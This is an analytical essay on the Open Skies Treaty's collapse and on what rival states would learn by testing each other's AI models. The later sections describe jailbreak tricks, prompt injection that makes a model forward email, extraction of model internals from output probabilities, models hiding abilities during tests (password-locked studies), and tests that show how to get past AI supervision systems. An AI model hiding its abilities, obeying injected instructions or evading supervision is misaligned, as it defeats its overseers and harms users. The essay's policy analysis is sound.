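Russia answered the charge by saying that American crews did not film only parks and beaches either. A former senior US official told *Arms Control Today* that the United States and its allies had used the flights to study Russian railways, including their potential for moving nuclear warheads, to photograph Russia's nuclear test site, and to preview places that inspectors would visit under other treaties. Previewing inspection sites fits the treaty's aim of checking arms control agreements. The railway pictures are harder to classify, because they could help a government notice preparations for war or decide which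 bridges to bomb.

### Whether satellites could replace the flights

Marshall Billingslea, the president's envoy for arms control, said on the day the United States announced its withdrawal that anyone could download "in a matter of seconds" commercial satellite pictures that met the treaty's original purpose. Critics asked what the flights could then be giving Russia that it could not get elsewhere.

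The administration's position was slightly less contradictory than this suggests, because the United States had better satellites than Russia and the flights could have helped Russia even if they were nearly useless to the United States. But Billingslea was talking about commercial satellite images, not secret American ones. If those images were good enough for European governments to watch Russian forces, they were presumably good enough for Russia to locate an American power station.

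Both sides also overstated what satellites could do. The table compares a treaty flight with a picture from a good commercial satellite.

| | Open Skies aircraft | Commercial satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Detail | Still cameras limited to 30 cm | About 31 cm per pixel from WorldView-3 |
| Cloud | The crew can sometimes fly beneath it | It blocks an ordinary camera |
| Route | The crew chooses it, within the treaty's rules | The orbit determines it |
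| Warning | The host has several days' notice | The buyer does not have to notify the country photographed |
| Refusal | The host can stop the flight, lawfully or not | The country below cannot stop the satellite passing |
| Trust in the picture | Both sides watch its collection, and every party can get a copy | The country concerned can call it biased or doctored |

The figures for detail are close but measure slightly different things. The treaty's figure is based on the narrowest bars a camera can separate, while the satellite's is the width of ground that one pixel covers. A camera usually needs slightly more than one pixel for each bar, so the aircraft's picture was probably a little sharper. The difference would hardly matter when looking for a barracks or a power station.

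The choice of route matters more. The former official said that aircraft could follow infrastructure, such as railways, that was hard to photograph in a single satellite pass. A Russian crew could have followed an American railway or power line in the same way. This makes the targeting charge more plausible and weakens the reply that satellites offered Russia everything the flights did, but it is far from evidence that Russia chose targets this way.

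The American right to copies of all Russia's pictures also gave only limited protection. If the crews handed over everything they collected, the United States could see what Russia had photographed, but not how Russia planned to use the pictures.

The allies benefited mainly from having photographs they could show to others. Governments rarely publish their best satellite pictures because these reveal how good the satellites are. Lavikainen counts 22 observation flights over Russia during the first phase of the war in Ukraine, and because the pictures were not secret, the parties could discuss them openly. In December 2018, after Russia seized Ukrainian sailors, the United States and five other countries made a special flight over Ukraine, at its invitation, to show support.

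The Trump administration told its allies that it was exploring ways to give them more images if the United States left the treaty. Pranay Vaddi, a former State Department official, warned that preparing classified images for release takes time, and that Russia would dispute commercial ones.

The refusal near Orenburg mattered for the same reason. The United States could presumably have watched the exercise by satellite. By stopping the aircraft, Russia mainly prevented Canada and the other parties from getting pictures they could all examine.

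### The notice of withdrawal

*Future of Open Skies Remains Bleak* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) cites a *Guardian* report of 5 April 2020 that Pompeo and the defence secretary, Mark Esper, had decided to go ahead with the withdrawal. By then Russia had allowed the slightly longer flight over Kaliningrad, and Gilmore had said in March that Russia was prepared to drop its reluctance to allow flights over major exercises. The United States did not wait to see whether Russia would do so, but nobody could have tested the promise that spring, because the coronavirus had stopped all flights since the middle of March.

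Pompeo said the United States might reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance. Ford would not say what Russia had to do, only that the administration would deal with that situation when it arose (Reif and Bugos, 2020, *U.S. to Withdraw From Open Skies Treaty*). Russia might have lifted the limit over Kaliningrad, but it was very unlikely to withdraw its recognition of Abkhazia and South Ossetia to save the treaty.

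Money probably played some part in the decision to withdraw. Congress had provided $41.5 million to continue replacing the two old American aircraft, but in March Esper said he had stopped the spending until the administration decided whether to stay in the treaty. Senator Tom Cotton, a long-standing opponent of the treaty, welcomed the withdrawal partly because the United States would no longer have to pay for new planes. Lavikainen also points to a belief among some influential Republicans that treaties restricting the United States were against its interests.

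Twelve European governments issued a statement that shared the American concerns about Russia's conduct but regretted the decision to leave the treaty, which they called "functioning and useful". Heiko Maas, the German foreign minister, said that Germany, France, Poland and Britain had repeatedly told Pompeo that the problems did not justify withdrawal.

Leaving was also an odd response to the targeting charge, because it would end Russian flights over American territory but still let Russia photograph Europe, including American bases there. The United States would lose its own flights over Russia and its right to copies of Russia's pictures. By then it had flown over Russia nearly 200 times, while Russia had made about 70 flights over the United States.

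In Congress, the argument was mostly about whether the president had broken the law. Section 1234 of the defence authorisation act for 2020 required the secretaries of state and defence to notify Congress at least 120 days before giving the treaty's other members notice of withdrawal. They had to state that withdrawal was in the interests of national security and that they had consulted the other members. The administration had sent the allies a questionnaire but did not send Congress the required notification.

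If the administration had observed the delay and notified Congress on 21 May, it could not have given notice under the treaty until 18 September. The treaty's six-month notice period would then have lasted until March 2021, after the next presidential term had begun. By giving notice on 22 May, the administration ensured that the United States would leave the treaty before a new president could stop the withdrawal.

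President Trump had objected to this kind of provision when he signed the act, saying that Congress could demand advance notice only where notice was feasible and consistent with his constitutional powers. The Justice Department had argued that no precedent allowed Congress to stop a president from leaving a treaty. On 28 May, members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee replied that the Constitution did not entitle the president to ignore a statute. The Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee supported withdrawal, while the committee's senior Democrat called it illegal. Don Bacon, a Republican congressman whose Nebraska district included the aircraft's base, called withdrawal a mistake and urged the administration to follow the act.

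The administration broke the statute's plain requirement, unless that requirement was unconstitutional. It is less clear whether this made the withdrawal invalid. The note in the *American Journal of International Law* cites two lawyers who observed that section 1234 does not expressly forbid withdrawing before Congress is notified. They also doubted that a court would hear the case. The treaty itself required only six months' notice, which the United States gave. NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said the withdrawal was consistent with the treaty.

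The parties discussed the consequences of the US withdrawal by video on 6 July, but the United States did not change its position. On 12 November, after Joe Biden had won the presidential election, Peter Jones, a former Canadian negotiator, proposed that the other parties pause the treaty one minute before midnight on 21 November. The pause would have allowed Biden to cancel the withdrawal after taking office. Diplomats reportedly discussed the idea in Vienna but did not adopt it.

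The United States left the treaty on 22 November 2020. Reif and Bugos (2020), in *U.S. Completes Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal*, report that the next day two Democratic House committee leaders again accused Trump of deliberately breaking the law. A senior official told the *Wall Street Journal* that the government had already begun disposing of the equipment, although the Air Force said it had not made a final decision about the two aircraft.

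## Russia's demand for limits on data sharing and its withdrawal, 2020–2021

Russia lost the right to fly over the United States on 22 November 2020, but US allies could still fly over Russia. Russian officials expected those allies to share their images with Washington. If they did, the United States would keep some of the treaty's benefits without allowing any more Russian flights over its territory.

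Russia raised the issue of data sharing as soon as the United States announced that it was leaving. Graef (2020), in *Saving the Open Skies Treaty*, quotes Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, who called such sharing "extremely troublesome" and wanted "solid guarantees" against it. Russia still seemed to intend to stay in the treaty. On 5 October 2020 the parties agreed on the next year's flights, and according to Davis, Russia replaced the flights it would have made over the United States with flights over Europe.

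### Two conditions for staying

Sergei Lavrov, by then Russia's foreign minister, set out the terms on 12 November, ten days before the American exit took effect. Reif and Bugos quote him as saying that the remaining parties must "legally confirm in writing" that they would not prohibit flights over any part of their territory, including areas with American bases, and would not give the United States data from flights over Russia.

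The demand about bases made sense because American forces in Europe were now among the few that Russia could still photograph under the treaty. Lavrov suggested that Washington would not want to allow such flights. The one precedent is weak. Graef writes in *The Skies are Closing In* that Poland had allegedly refused one leg of a Russian flight over the American missile defence base at Redzikowo, and that Russia was able to make the flight later. Russia was also asking for complete access to other countries while limiting flights over Kaliningrad.

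The treaty already gave Russia the access it wanted, since a crew may plan a route over any point in a party's territory. The treaty is less clear about sharing data. The text published by the Government of Canada requires that data "be made available to States Parties" and used only for the treaty's purposes. The United States lost its right to request copies when it withdrew, but no article expressly forbids a party to give its own copy to a non-party.

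In a separate decision, 9/02, the Open Skies Consultative Commission classed the data as "sensitive information" and required governments to keep it secure. Graef adds that the parties did not share it even with NATO as an organisation. Together, these rules seem to prohibit onward sharing with the United States, because listing who may receive the pictures would have little point if any recipient could pass them to anyone else. Still, Russia had found a real gap in the wording, since a government that wanted to help Washington could have argued that warning an ally about Russian troop movements served the treaty's aim of preventing conflict.

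Russia proposed to close the gap by amending Decision 9/02 to ban transfers to third parties. Graef's articles differ on whether it submitted the draft in November or on 11 December. The commission could probably have adopted such a ban without parliamentary ratification, because the treaty lets it change data-sharing arrangements by consensus.

The other parties replied that both obligations already bound them, so they had no need to promise again. Many doubted that the amendment was necessary, but they agreed to discuss it. The next meeting was due on 25 January 2021.

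### Whether anyone could have checked the promise

Under the treaty, the photographed state learns what the camera recorded and which parties have asked for copies, but not what happens to the negative afterwards. Suppose a Swedish crew had photographed a Russian airfield on film. Sweden would lawfully keep the negative, and if a Swedish officer made an extra print for an American colleague, Russia's own copy would show no sign of it. Even if Russia could inspect the Swedish archive, which the treaty does not allow, it would find the negative where it should be. The officer could also tell the American how many aircraft he had counted without handing over a print.

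Digital cameras make copying even easier. In 2020, only Russian and Romanian aircraft used them. Graef explains that crews saved the data on removable media and processed it on equipment with no wireless connection or link to any other network. This helps against hackers and careless staff but does much less to prevent copying that the government itself orders.

Oleg Bushuev, who headed conventional arms control at the Russian foreign ministry, said there were "distinct blueprints and ideas" for preventing leaks, but Russia did not disclose any technical measures. It might have asked for a hidden mark in each copy, different for every recipient, so that a leaked picture could be traced to its source. But Russia would have had to obtain the leaked picture to read the mark, and the state that made the flight would also have held the unmarked original.

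In September 2020, Graef recommended that European governments and Canada publicly reaffirm that they would not share the data with outsiders. He conceded that nobody could verify such a pledge but thought it would matter politically. It would at least have made a later leak more embarrassing, though it could not have reassured a government that already assumed its neighbours would cheat.

### From the ultimatum to the exit

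President Putin seemed to assume that NATO members would share their Open Skies data with the United States. At his annual news conference on 17 December 2020, he said Russia could not let them fly over it and "make everything available to our US partners", as quoted in Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*.

Five days later the Russian foreign ministry told the other parties that Russia would begin leaving the treaty unless they accepted the draft amendment in advance, in a legally binding form, and agreed to Russia's earlier demands before 1 January. On 30 December, 16 European governments, including those of Germany and France, expressed "surprise" and refused, but offered to hold an extraordinary meeting of the commission. Davis does not list Britain, Poland, Italy or Canada among the 16.

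On 15 January 2021 Russia's foreign ministry announced that the country was starting domestic procedures for withdrawal. In a statement reprinted in New Defence Order. Strategy's *Russia Withdraws from the Treaty on Open Skies*, the ministry said the United States had left "under an artificial pretext" and had essentially destroyed the treaty's balance of interests. It also complained that America's allies had not supported Russia's proposals. A NATO spokesman answered that Russia's "selective implementation" had been undermining the treaty for some time, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia May Leave Open Skies Treaty*.

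After the announcement, Russia still had time to change its mind. On 11 February Ryabkov said it "might somehow adjust the decision" if the new American president, Joe Biden, showed he was willing to rejoin. But he ruled out concessions, and another Russian official had already said Moscow would not accept any special procedure to make an American return easier.

A US return to the treaty would have been difficult. Biden had condemned the withdrawal as a candidate, and he gave senior State Department posts to supporters of the treaty. But rejoining in the ordinary way required the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. The alternatives were to bypass the Senate or to claim that the United States had never lawfully left. Graef quotes a memo of 31 March in which the State Department told allies that rejoining a treaty "that Russia continues to violate" would send the "wrong message". A few days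 later, the US Air Force confirmed that it planned to retire both of its observation aircraft. The State Department continued to say publicly that it had not made a final decision.

On 27 May the administration told Russia that the United States would not rejoin the treaty. The lower house of the Russian parliament had already voted unanimously for withdrawal on 19 May. The upper house agreed on 2 June, and Putin signed the law on 7 June (Isachenkov, 2021, *Putin confirms Russian exit from Open Skies Treaty*). Russia sent its formal notice on 18 June. When the parties met by video on 20 July to discuss the consequences, Ryabkov told them that Russia would not reverse its decision. Russia left on 18 December 2021, six months after giving notice.

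### A grievance or a pretext

Russia had reason to feel cheated. For 18 years, Russia and the United States had let each other photograph their territory. If American allies kept sharing their images with Washington, the United States would still receive some pictures of Russia, but Russia would get nothing comparable in return.

Russia's past conduct also suggests that it valued the flights. It had spent heavily on its new aircraft and digital cameras, and had used almost all of its allotted flights. In April 2021 Konstantin Gavrilov, who led the Russian delegation in Vienna, said on Russian television, "We would like to be a party to this treaty," but added that Russia had to follow the United States out (TASS, *Moscow would want to remain party to the Open Skies Treaty*). He had an obvious interest in blaming Washington.

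The argument that the images themselves endangered Russia is much weaker. American satellites could collect images at least as good as those from treaty flights, so Graef concluded that Russia cared more about its standing relative to the United States than about military secrecy. Gavrilov more or less conceded this after the July conference. The headline of Interfax's *Russia, U.S. will be able to track military movements from space* (2021) summarises his view. He also thought European countries would lose most if the treaty ended.

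Aircraft can still photograph some things better than satellites can, but the allies would have had less to pass on than before. The American planes could fly more than 6,000 km and had made most of the flights over Siberia from Ulan-Ude, while Swedish and Romanian aircraft had a range of less than 3,000 km. The Europeans would have needed new refuelling arrangements or a Russian plane to photograph the most distant parts of Russia.

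Russia does not seem to have made a serious attempt to get the guarantees that winter. It gave governments about ten days over Christmas to bind themselves to a text they were due to discuss in January. By then it had stopped its own flights and imposed quarantine rules on foreign crews that made it practically impossible to fly on the treaty's timetable. The pandemic may have justified some of this, but Russia was demanding new guarantees about flights that its own rules largely prevented.

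Graef, writing in January 2021, could not tell whether the ultimatum was brinkmanship or an attempt to shift the blame. He thought opponents of the treaty in the Russian leadership, apparently including Putin, had prevailed because they cared more about competing with the United States than about building confidence with Europe.

Russia most likely resented the loss of reciprocity and objected to data sharing because that was the most respectable way to complain about it. It said repeatedly that an American return could change its mind, but said little to suggest that a better-worded European promise would. This evidence is not conclusive, because an American return would also have settled the data dispute by making the United States a lawful recipient again.

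The Europeans could have tested Russia's motives by accepting an explicit ban on sharing data with outsiders. They would have given up little, since they said the treaty already prohibited such sharing. They may have feared that signing under an ultimatum would invite more demands or imply that the existing rule did not bind them. But if they had accepted and Russia had left anyway, Moscow would have found it much harder to blame them.

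### What is left of the treaty

The treaty is still in force in late 2026, with 32 parties, according to the OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission*. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Officially Leaves Open Skies Treaty* reported that the Russian foreign ministry had said Belarus would leave too, but Belarus is still a party.

Belarus had always taken part jointly with Russia, using Russian equipment, until Russia ended the arrangement in June 2021. At a review conference in October 2025, a Belarusian diplomat, Vasily Pavlov, said his country had no observation aircraft, suitable airfields or trained staff of its own. It had asked Germany and Romania about leasing a plane, but they had replied that talks were impossible in the current political and military circumstances. BelTA's *MFA* (2025), a report from the Belarusian state news agency, also gives his claim that the American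 and Russian departures had reduced the area covered by the treaty by 80 per cent. That figure is too high, because the two countries made up roughly 60 per cent of the parties' land. It would be about right only if Canada had also left.

The larger loss is that Russia's exit left the remaining parties with few places they want to photograph. Almost a third of all flights, and more than half of Canada's, had been over Russia and Belarus, and NATO members agreed long ago not to fly over one another. Graef expected Western interest to shift to Belarus, Ukraine and possibly Georgia and Bosnia and Herzegovina.

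Bosnia's defence ministry announced two flights over its territory for 2026. Dnevni avaz's *Najavljen promatrački let nad Bosnom i Hercegovinom po Ugovoru „Otvoreno nebo* reported that a German Airbus would carry representatives from Croatia, France, the Czech Republic and Hungary in May. RTV Slon's *Od 7. do 11. septembra promatrački let iznad BiH* reported plans for a Romanian flight in September with the Benelux countries, Spain and Portugal. Such flights keep crews in practice and the procedures in use, but participants can learn little from them about Russia, the military power they most wanted to watch.

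In 2021 several researchers and former officials suggested new uses for the treaty, such as flights over the Arctic, environmental monitoring and disaster relief. That July, Germany demonstrated one such use, though outside the treaty, when its new Open Skies aircraft photographed flood damage in the west of the country. These suggestions were made before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and they mostly concerned other uses for the aircraft. If any government has since proposed a way to bring both Russia and the United States back into the treaty, the proposal has attracted little notice.

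## What rival states would learn by testing each other's AI systems

Rival testing means that a state evaluates a competing state's AI systems, either alone or jointly with that competitor. By late November 2026, the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, had not announced any agreement to do this. Allied governments test models together, American and British officials test Chinese models that anyone can download, and the American and Chinese governments have begun discussing testing methods.

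### Testing with allies and testing without permission

In December 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes, government bodies that evaluate advanced models, published a joint test of OpenAI's o1 that they had run before its release. A month earlier the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which did not include China, had held a pilot exercise. Its members used testing software from Britain and Singapore, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). Although their governments were on friendly terms, they chose a model that Meta had already made public and tested it on subjects that revealed little: its general knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its command of several languages.

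Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and whoever holds them can run and alter it. Several leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights. Any government can download them and test the model on its own computers without asking, much as it can photograph a missile field from a satellite.

In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the American safety institute, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick for getting round refusals, the most secure of the three complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, while the American models in the comparison complied with 8 per cent. In July 2026 the British institute, by then called the AI Security Institute, published a study of the cyber abilities of Chinese models with public weights.

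China cannot do the same, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models private. An exchange of tests on released models would therefore give Chinese testers more new access than American ones. For these models, the United States is the more closed country, as the Soviet Union was when Eisenhower proposed observation flights. But American testers cannot download unreleased Chinese models or any versions the Chinese armed forces have adapted, which may be the ones Washington most wants to see.

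### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese governments held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in 2023, and a dialogue devoted to AI followed in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended the Geneva talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally regarded any American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap. In November 2024 the two presidents nevertheless agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest in talks revived in the spring of 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems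 alarmed both governments.

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, he and President Trump agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprints the key passages from both governments. Neither passage mentions testing, and the main difference between them is that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

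On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be a much smaller step than letting each country test the other's models.

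After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that month, Bessent said in an interview that the two leaders had agreed that no AI system should launch a major military operation on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Bessent also said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead, which does not suggest that Washington was about to open its own models to Chinese testers.

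The United States and China had confirmed another round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested three topics in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*: a shared classification of risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a wider framework that would give China and other countries a fuller say. Mutual testing was not among them. Abiri (2026), in the Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, proposed discussing what developers must do before they release a system. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", as quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

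Even the incident channel would pass on some of what a test reveals. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. A useful warning would have to describe what the agent did and perhaps how it escaped, which would reveal to the other side how the developer's controls had failed. Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how the two governments protected sensitive information.

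### What each level of access allows

If two rivals agreed to test each other's models, they would have to decide how much access to give. The table lists five levels. A higher level does not always include the ones below it, because a host could switch off the safeguards on a model and still show the tester only the model's answers.

| Access | What the tester can check | What else the tester can learn or take |
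|---|---|---|
| Answers only | How the system behaves for an ordinary user, including what it refuses | Its strengths and weak points, and text for training another model |
| Output probabilities | How close the system came to answering differently | Richer training material and, if the host is careless, facts about the system's internal design |
| Safeguards off | What the system can do when it does not refuse | The dangerous answers themselves |
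| The right to retrain it | Whether it is hiding abilities, and how easily training removes its safeguards | How to make it more dangerous |
| The weights | All of this in private, along with the system's internal workings | The whole system, permanently |

A tester who sees only a system's answers can show that it is able to do something more easily than that it is not. Suppose a system does something dangerous once in every 1,000 attempts. A tester who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 37 per cent chance (0.999^1,000) of never seeing it, and needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Checking 50 kinds of dangerous behaviour to that standard would take about 150,000 attempts, and the tester would still have to trust the host that this was the system it uses.

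Seeing a model's output probabilities can save testers some of this work. A language model calculates a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next, and then picks one. A model might refuse a request after giving a probability of 0.1 per cent to a word that would have begun a helpful answer. A tester who sees the probabilities learns this from one question. This is only partial evidence that the model would sometimes help, because it might still have refused later in the sentence.

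The same numbers can reveal how the host built the model. Just before it calculates the probabilities, a model reduces what it has worked out about the text to a list of *d* numbers, where *d* is its internal width. It multiplies this list, *h*, by a final table of weights, *W*, to get a score for each possible next word:

scores = *W* × *h*

A model may choose among 100,000 words and pieces of words, while its width, *d*, is only a few thousand. However many questions an outsider asks, the lists of scores can vary in at most *d* independent ways. An outsider who collects more than *d* lists can normally find the width by counting how many are independent.

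Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted parts of commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. OpenAI's service displayed only the few most likely words, but customers could raise the score of any word they chose. The researchers raised the scores of one word after another until each appeared, then calculated its original score. For less than $20, they found the widths of two older OpenAI models, 1,024 and 2,048, and recovered their final tables of weights, apart from an ambiguity that cannot be resolved mathematically. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model then in wide use.

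OpenAI and Google changed their services in response, and many later models do not give customers probabilities at all. The width was a fairly minor secret, since nobody can rebuild a model from it. But OpenAI had not meant to disclose it, and a tester who asked for probabilities for honest reasons might unintentionally learn similar information.

When an AI system refuses a request, the tester learns that its safeguards worked, but not whether it could have done what was asked. To find out what a thief or a determined attacker could get from the system, the tester needs a version with the safeguards switched off. If the system is good at breaking into computers, that version will give the tester working methods of attack.

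A system might also hide an ability, either because its developer trained it to or because it has learned to do badly on tests. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform poorly unless a password appeared in the question, then trained them further without the password. A few good examples of the task were often enough to restore the hidden ability. This gives a suspicious government a strong reason to want the right to retrain a rival's model. The rival also has a strong reason to refuse, because the training that uncovers a dangerous ability may leave the tester in control of a system that uses it freely.

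A tester who has a copy of the model's weights no longer needs the host to run the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The host cannot take the copy back or find out what the tester does with it.

More access makes the host more vulnerable, but it can make the tester less vulnerable. If the tester sends questions to the host's computers, the host can record them all, whereas a tester who has the model's weights can ask questions in private. The two governments would therefore disagree about access even if both wanted an honest test.

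### What a test gives away about the host

Capability leakage occurs when testing gives the other side knowledge that helps it build, copy or attack an AI system. A tester can also learn how capable the rival is, which may be worth knowing even if it doesn't help with any of those things.

A test score for a model already on sale adds little, because companies advertise their results and customers can run their own tests. A score for an unreleased model is more sensitive. A government that found its rival a year ahead might rush its own programme or consider sabotage, while one that found its rival far behind might feel free to take risks. This is Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between monitoring and security. It is especially difficult here because the tester often wants to know how capable the system is, so the host cannot withhold that information as an unrelated secret.

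Weaknesses are more immediately useful to an attacker. Suppose a ministry uses a model to sort its email, and a tester discovers that instructions hidden in a message can make the model forward other messages to a stranger. If the test ran on the host's computers, the host can check its records and repair the fault, perhaps before anyone exploits it. But if the tester had the weights, the host knows only what the tester chooses to report. UNSCOM similarly had to trust the National Security Agency to hand over everything relevant from the Iraqi intercepts.

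CAISI's published results on DeepSeek showed roughly how the company's models compared with American ones, and that a well-known trick got DeepSeek's models to answer requests they would normally refuse. DeepSeek had accepted the risk of such findings by publishing its weights, which let anyone test the models. Companies that keep their weights private have chosen to avoid that risk, and a testing agreement would expose them to some of it.

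### Copying a model by questioning it

A developer can train a model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation. The result is not an exact copy, but it can have much of the original's skill for far less than the original cost. Companies lawfully distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but they usually forbid competitors from distilling them.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within a day. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to a congressional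 committee the same month. Google reported a campaign that used more than 100,000 questions to try to make its Gemini model write out its reasoning.

These figures come from the accusers, which had a commercial interest in making the threat look serious. Anthropic did not publish the records behind its numbers or show how much the copying had improved the three companies' models. Still, the 150,000 attempts in the invented test above equal the number Anthropic reported for the smallest of the three campaigns, so a host could not tell an honest tester from a copyist by the number of questions alone. It might be able to tell from their content, since someone copying a model's programming skill has little reason to ask about nerve agents.

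In 2024, Carlini and colleagues showed that probabilities exposed part of a model's structure. Companies now worry more about losing the answers themselves, particularly long passages of reasoning, and they often give customers only a summary of these. The full reasoning is some of the best training material a model produces, but a safety tester would have a good reason to ask for it, because it may show that a system detected that it was being tested.

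If Chinese companies can already collect millions of answers through fraudulent accounts, official testing of released models would generally add little to the danger. Testing could add more if the model were unreleased, or if it answered without safeguards and showed all its reasoning, because ordinary customers cannot get those answers.

In the terms used for UNSCOM and Open Skies, training a model on test transcripts would be secondary use, even if the testers had collected every transcript properly. If a government passed the transcripts to one of its companies, that would be onward sharing unless the agreement allowed it. An American company would find it very hard to prove that a Chinese model had been trained on a few thousand test answers among billions of other documents. This would be a worse form of the problem Russia faced in 2020, when it could not have detected an extra print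 of a photograph.

### What the questions give away about the tester

The tester also reveals information to the host. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the tester has to ask about the steps where real attempts fail, not just textbook facts, and has to know which answers are right. A host that reads the questions learns which steps the tester's experts consider difficult. If it also sees how they marked the answers, it learns some of the solutions.

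Cyber tests make this problem worse. If the tester asks a model to exploit a software flaw that is not publicly known, the host learns of the flaw and could repair its own computers or use the flaw against others. When UNMOVIC asked a government about a particular Iraqi factory, it also revealed what its inspectors suspected, but the government could not use the question itself to attack anyone.

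Bucknall and colleagues point to another sensitive part of an evaluation, the methods testers use to get the best performance out of a model. Their example is the instruction to "think step by step", which significantly improved language models' results on many tasks and was later built into some developers' systems. A tester who used a better method on a rival's computers would teach the rival how to improve its model. A good set of tests for a dangerous skill also gives anyone trying to develop that skill a way to measure progress.

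This makes Bessent's "best practices" harder to judge than they sound. Two governments could exchange a list of subjects that developers ought to test without losing much. But exchanging the methods that draw out a model's most dangerous abilities could give away more than letting each other ask a few hundred ordinary questions.

### Which kinds of cooperation leak least

Bucknall and colleagues compare four kinds of technical cooperation between rivals. They ask whether each would advance AI abilities in general, help one rival more than the other, expose sensitive information, or give someone an opportunity to do harm. They conclude that rivals can more easily cooperate on researching verification methods and writing shared protocols than on building shared infrastructure or evaluating models. They base this conclusion on reasoning rather than measurement, and they do not argue that rivals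 should avoid the two harder kinds.

Protocols seem the safest. They are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident, and governments can write them from what both sides already know. The main danger is political, because states and companies tend to push for standards that favour themselves.

Research on verification methods also starts from claims the host has already made, such as how much computing power a data centre used, and the researchers only need to find a way to confirm them. But a partner could secretly build a flaw into a method and use it later to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the methods in public and paying outsiders to find faults. They also warn that inspectors who visited a data centre to check its computing power could learn about its security, so the research may be safe to share even when the resulting inspections are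 not.

This kind of verification has been compared to Open Skies, whose parties used certified sensors with a fixed resolution, but the comparison is only partly right. The treaty did not limit crews to confirming what the host had already declared, so they could find something they had not been told about, as an AI tester could.

Sharing powerful computers is riskier than sharing testing software, because a partner could tamper with the computers or use them for other work, whereas each side can run the software on questions it keeps to itself. Bucknall and colleagues also think that rivals could test each other's systems for supervising AI without the dangers of testing the models directly. This seems too optimistic, because a test that shows which kinds of misbehaviour a supervision system misses also shows how to get past it.

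Among evaluations, they prefer subjects such as false or biased answers, which require no secret knowledge of weapons. Rivals could begin there, as the allied institutes did, but knowing how often the other's chatbot gives false answers is unlikely to make either government feel much safer. The tests that would reassure them, on cyber attack, biological weapons and loss of control over AI agents, also leak the most information.

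In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. These early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Some AI safety methods may be similarly safe to share. Others, such as the widely used method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, also make models more useful, so sharing them would help a rival compete.

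### Where the historical comparison fails

A tester who leaves with a model's weights has the system itself and can copy it. Neither UNSCOM nor Open Skies offers guidance on a loss of that kind. Even if every charge against UNSCOM was true, American intelligence obtained only information about Iraq's army and Saddam's guards. The two cases are more useful for lower levels of access, where the tester takes away only information and the dispute is about who receives it.

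Companies own the most advanced systems in the United States, and private firms develop many of China's. Iraq's government could open its own factories, and an Open Skies party could open its own airspace, but Washington would have to persuade or compel OpenAI or Anthropic to admit Chinese testers. Triolo makes a similar point about the incident channel, which he thinks would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report incidents. VOA reports that Trump has said he opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, so he may not want to impose such rules. International inspectors have long visited private chemical plants and nuclear facilities, so the difference from earlier inspections is one of degree, but those firms were seldom competing with the inspectors' countrymen to build the same product.

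A weakness in an AI system can also be exploited immediately. A photograph of an airfield is mostly dangerous in a war, and a government that bombs the airfield can hardly hide it. Someone who has learned how to hijack a rival's AI agents could try it the same day and leave little evidence of who was responsible. However, Iraq could not move a barracks every time an inspector saw it, whereas a company can often fix its software within days, although it cannot fix copies that other people have already downloaded.

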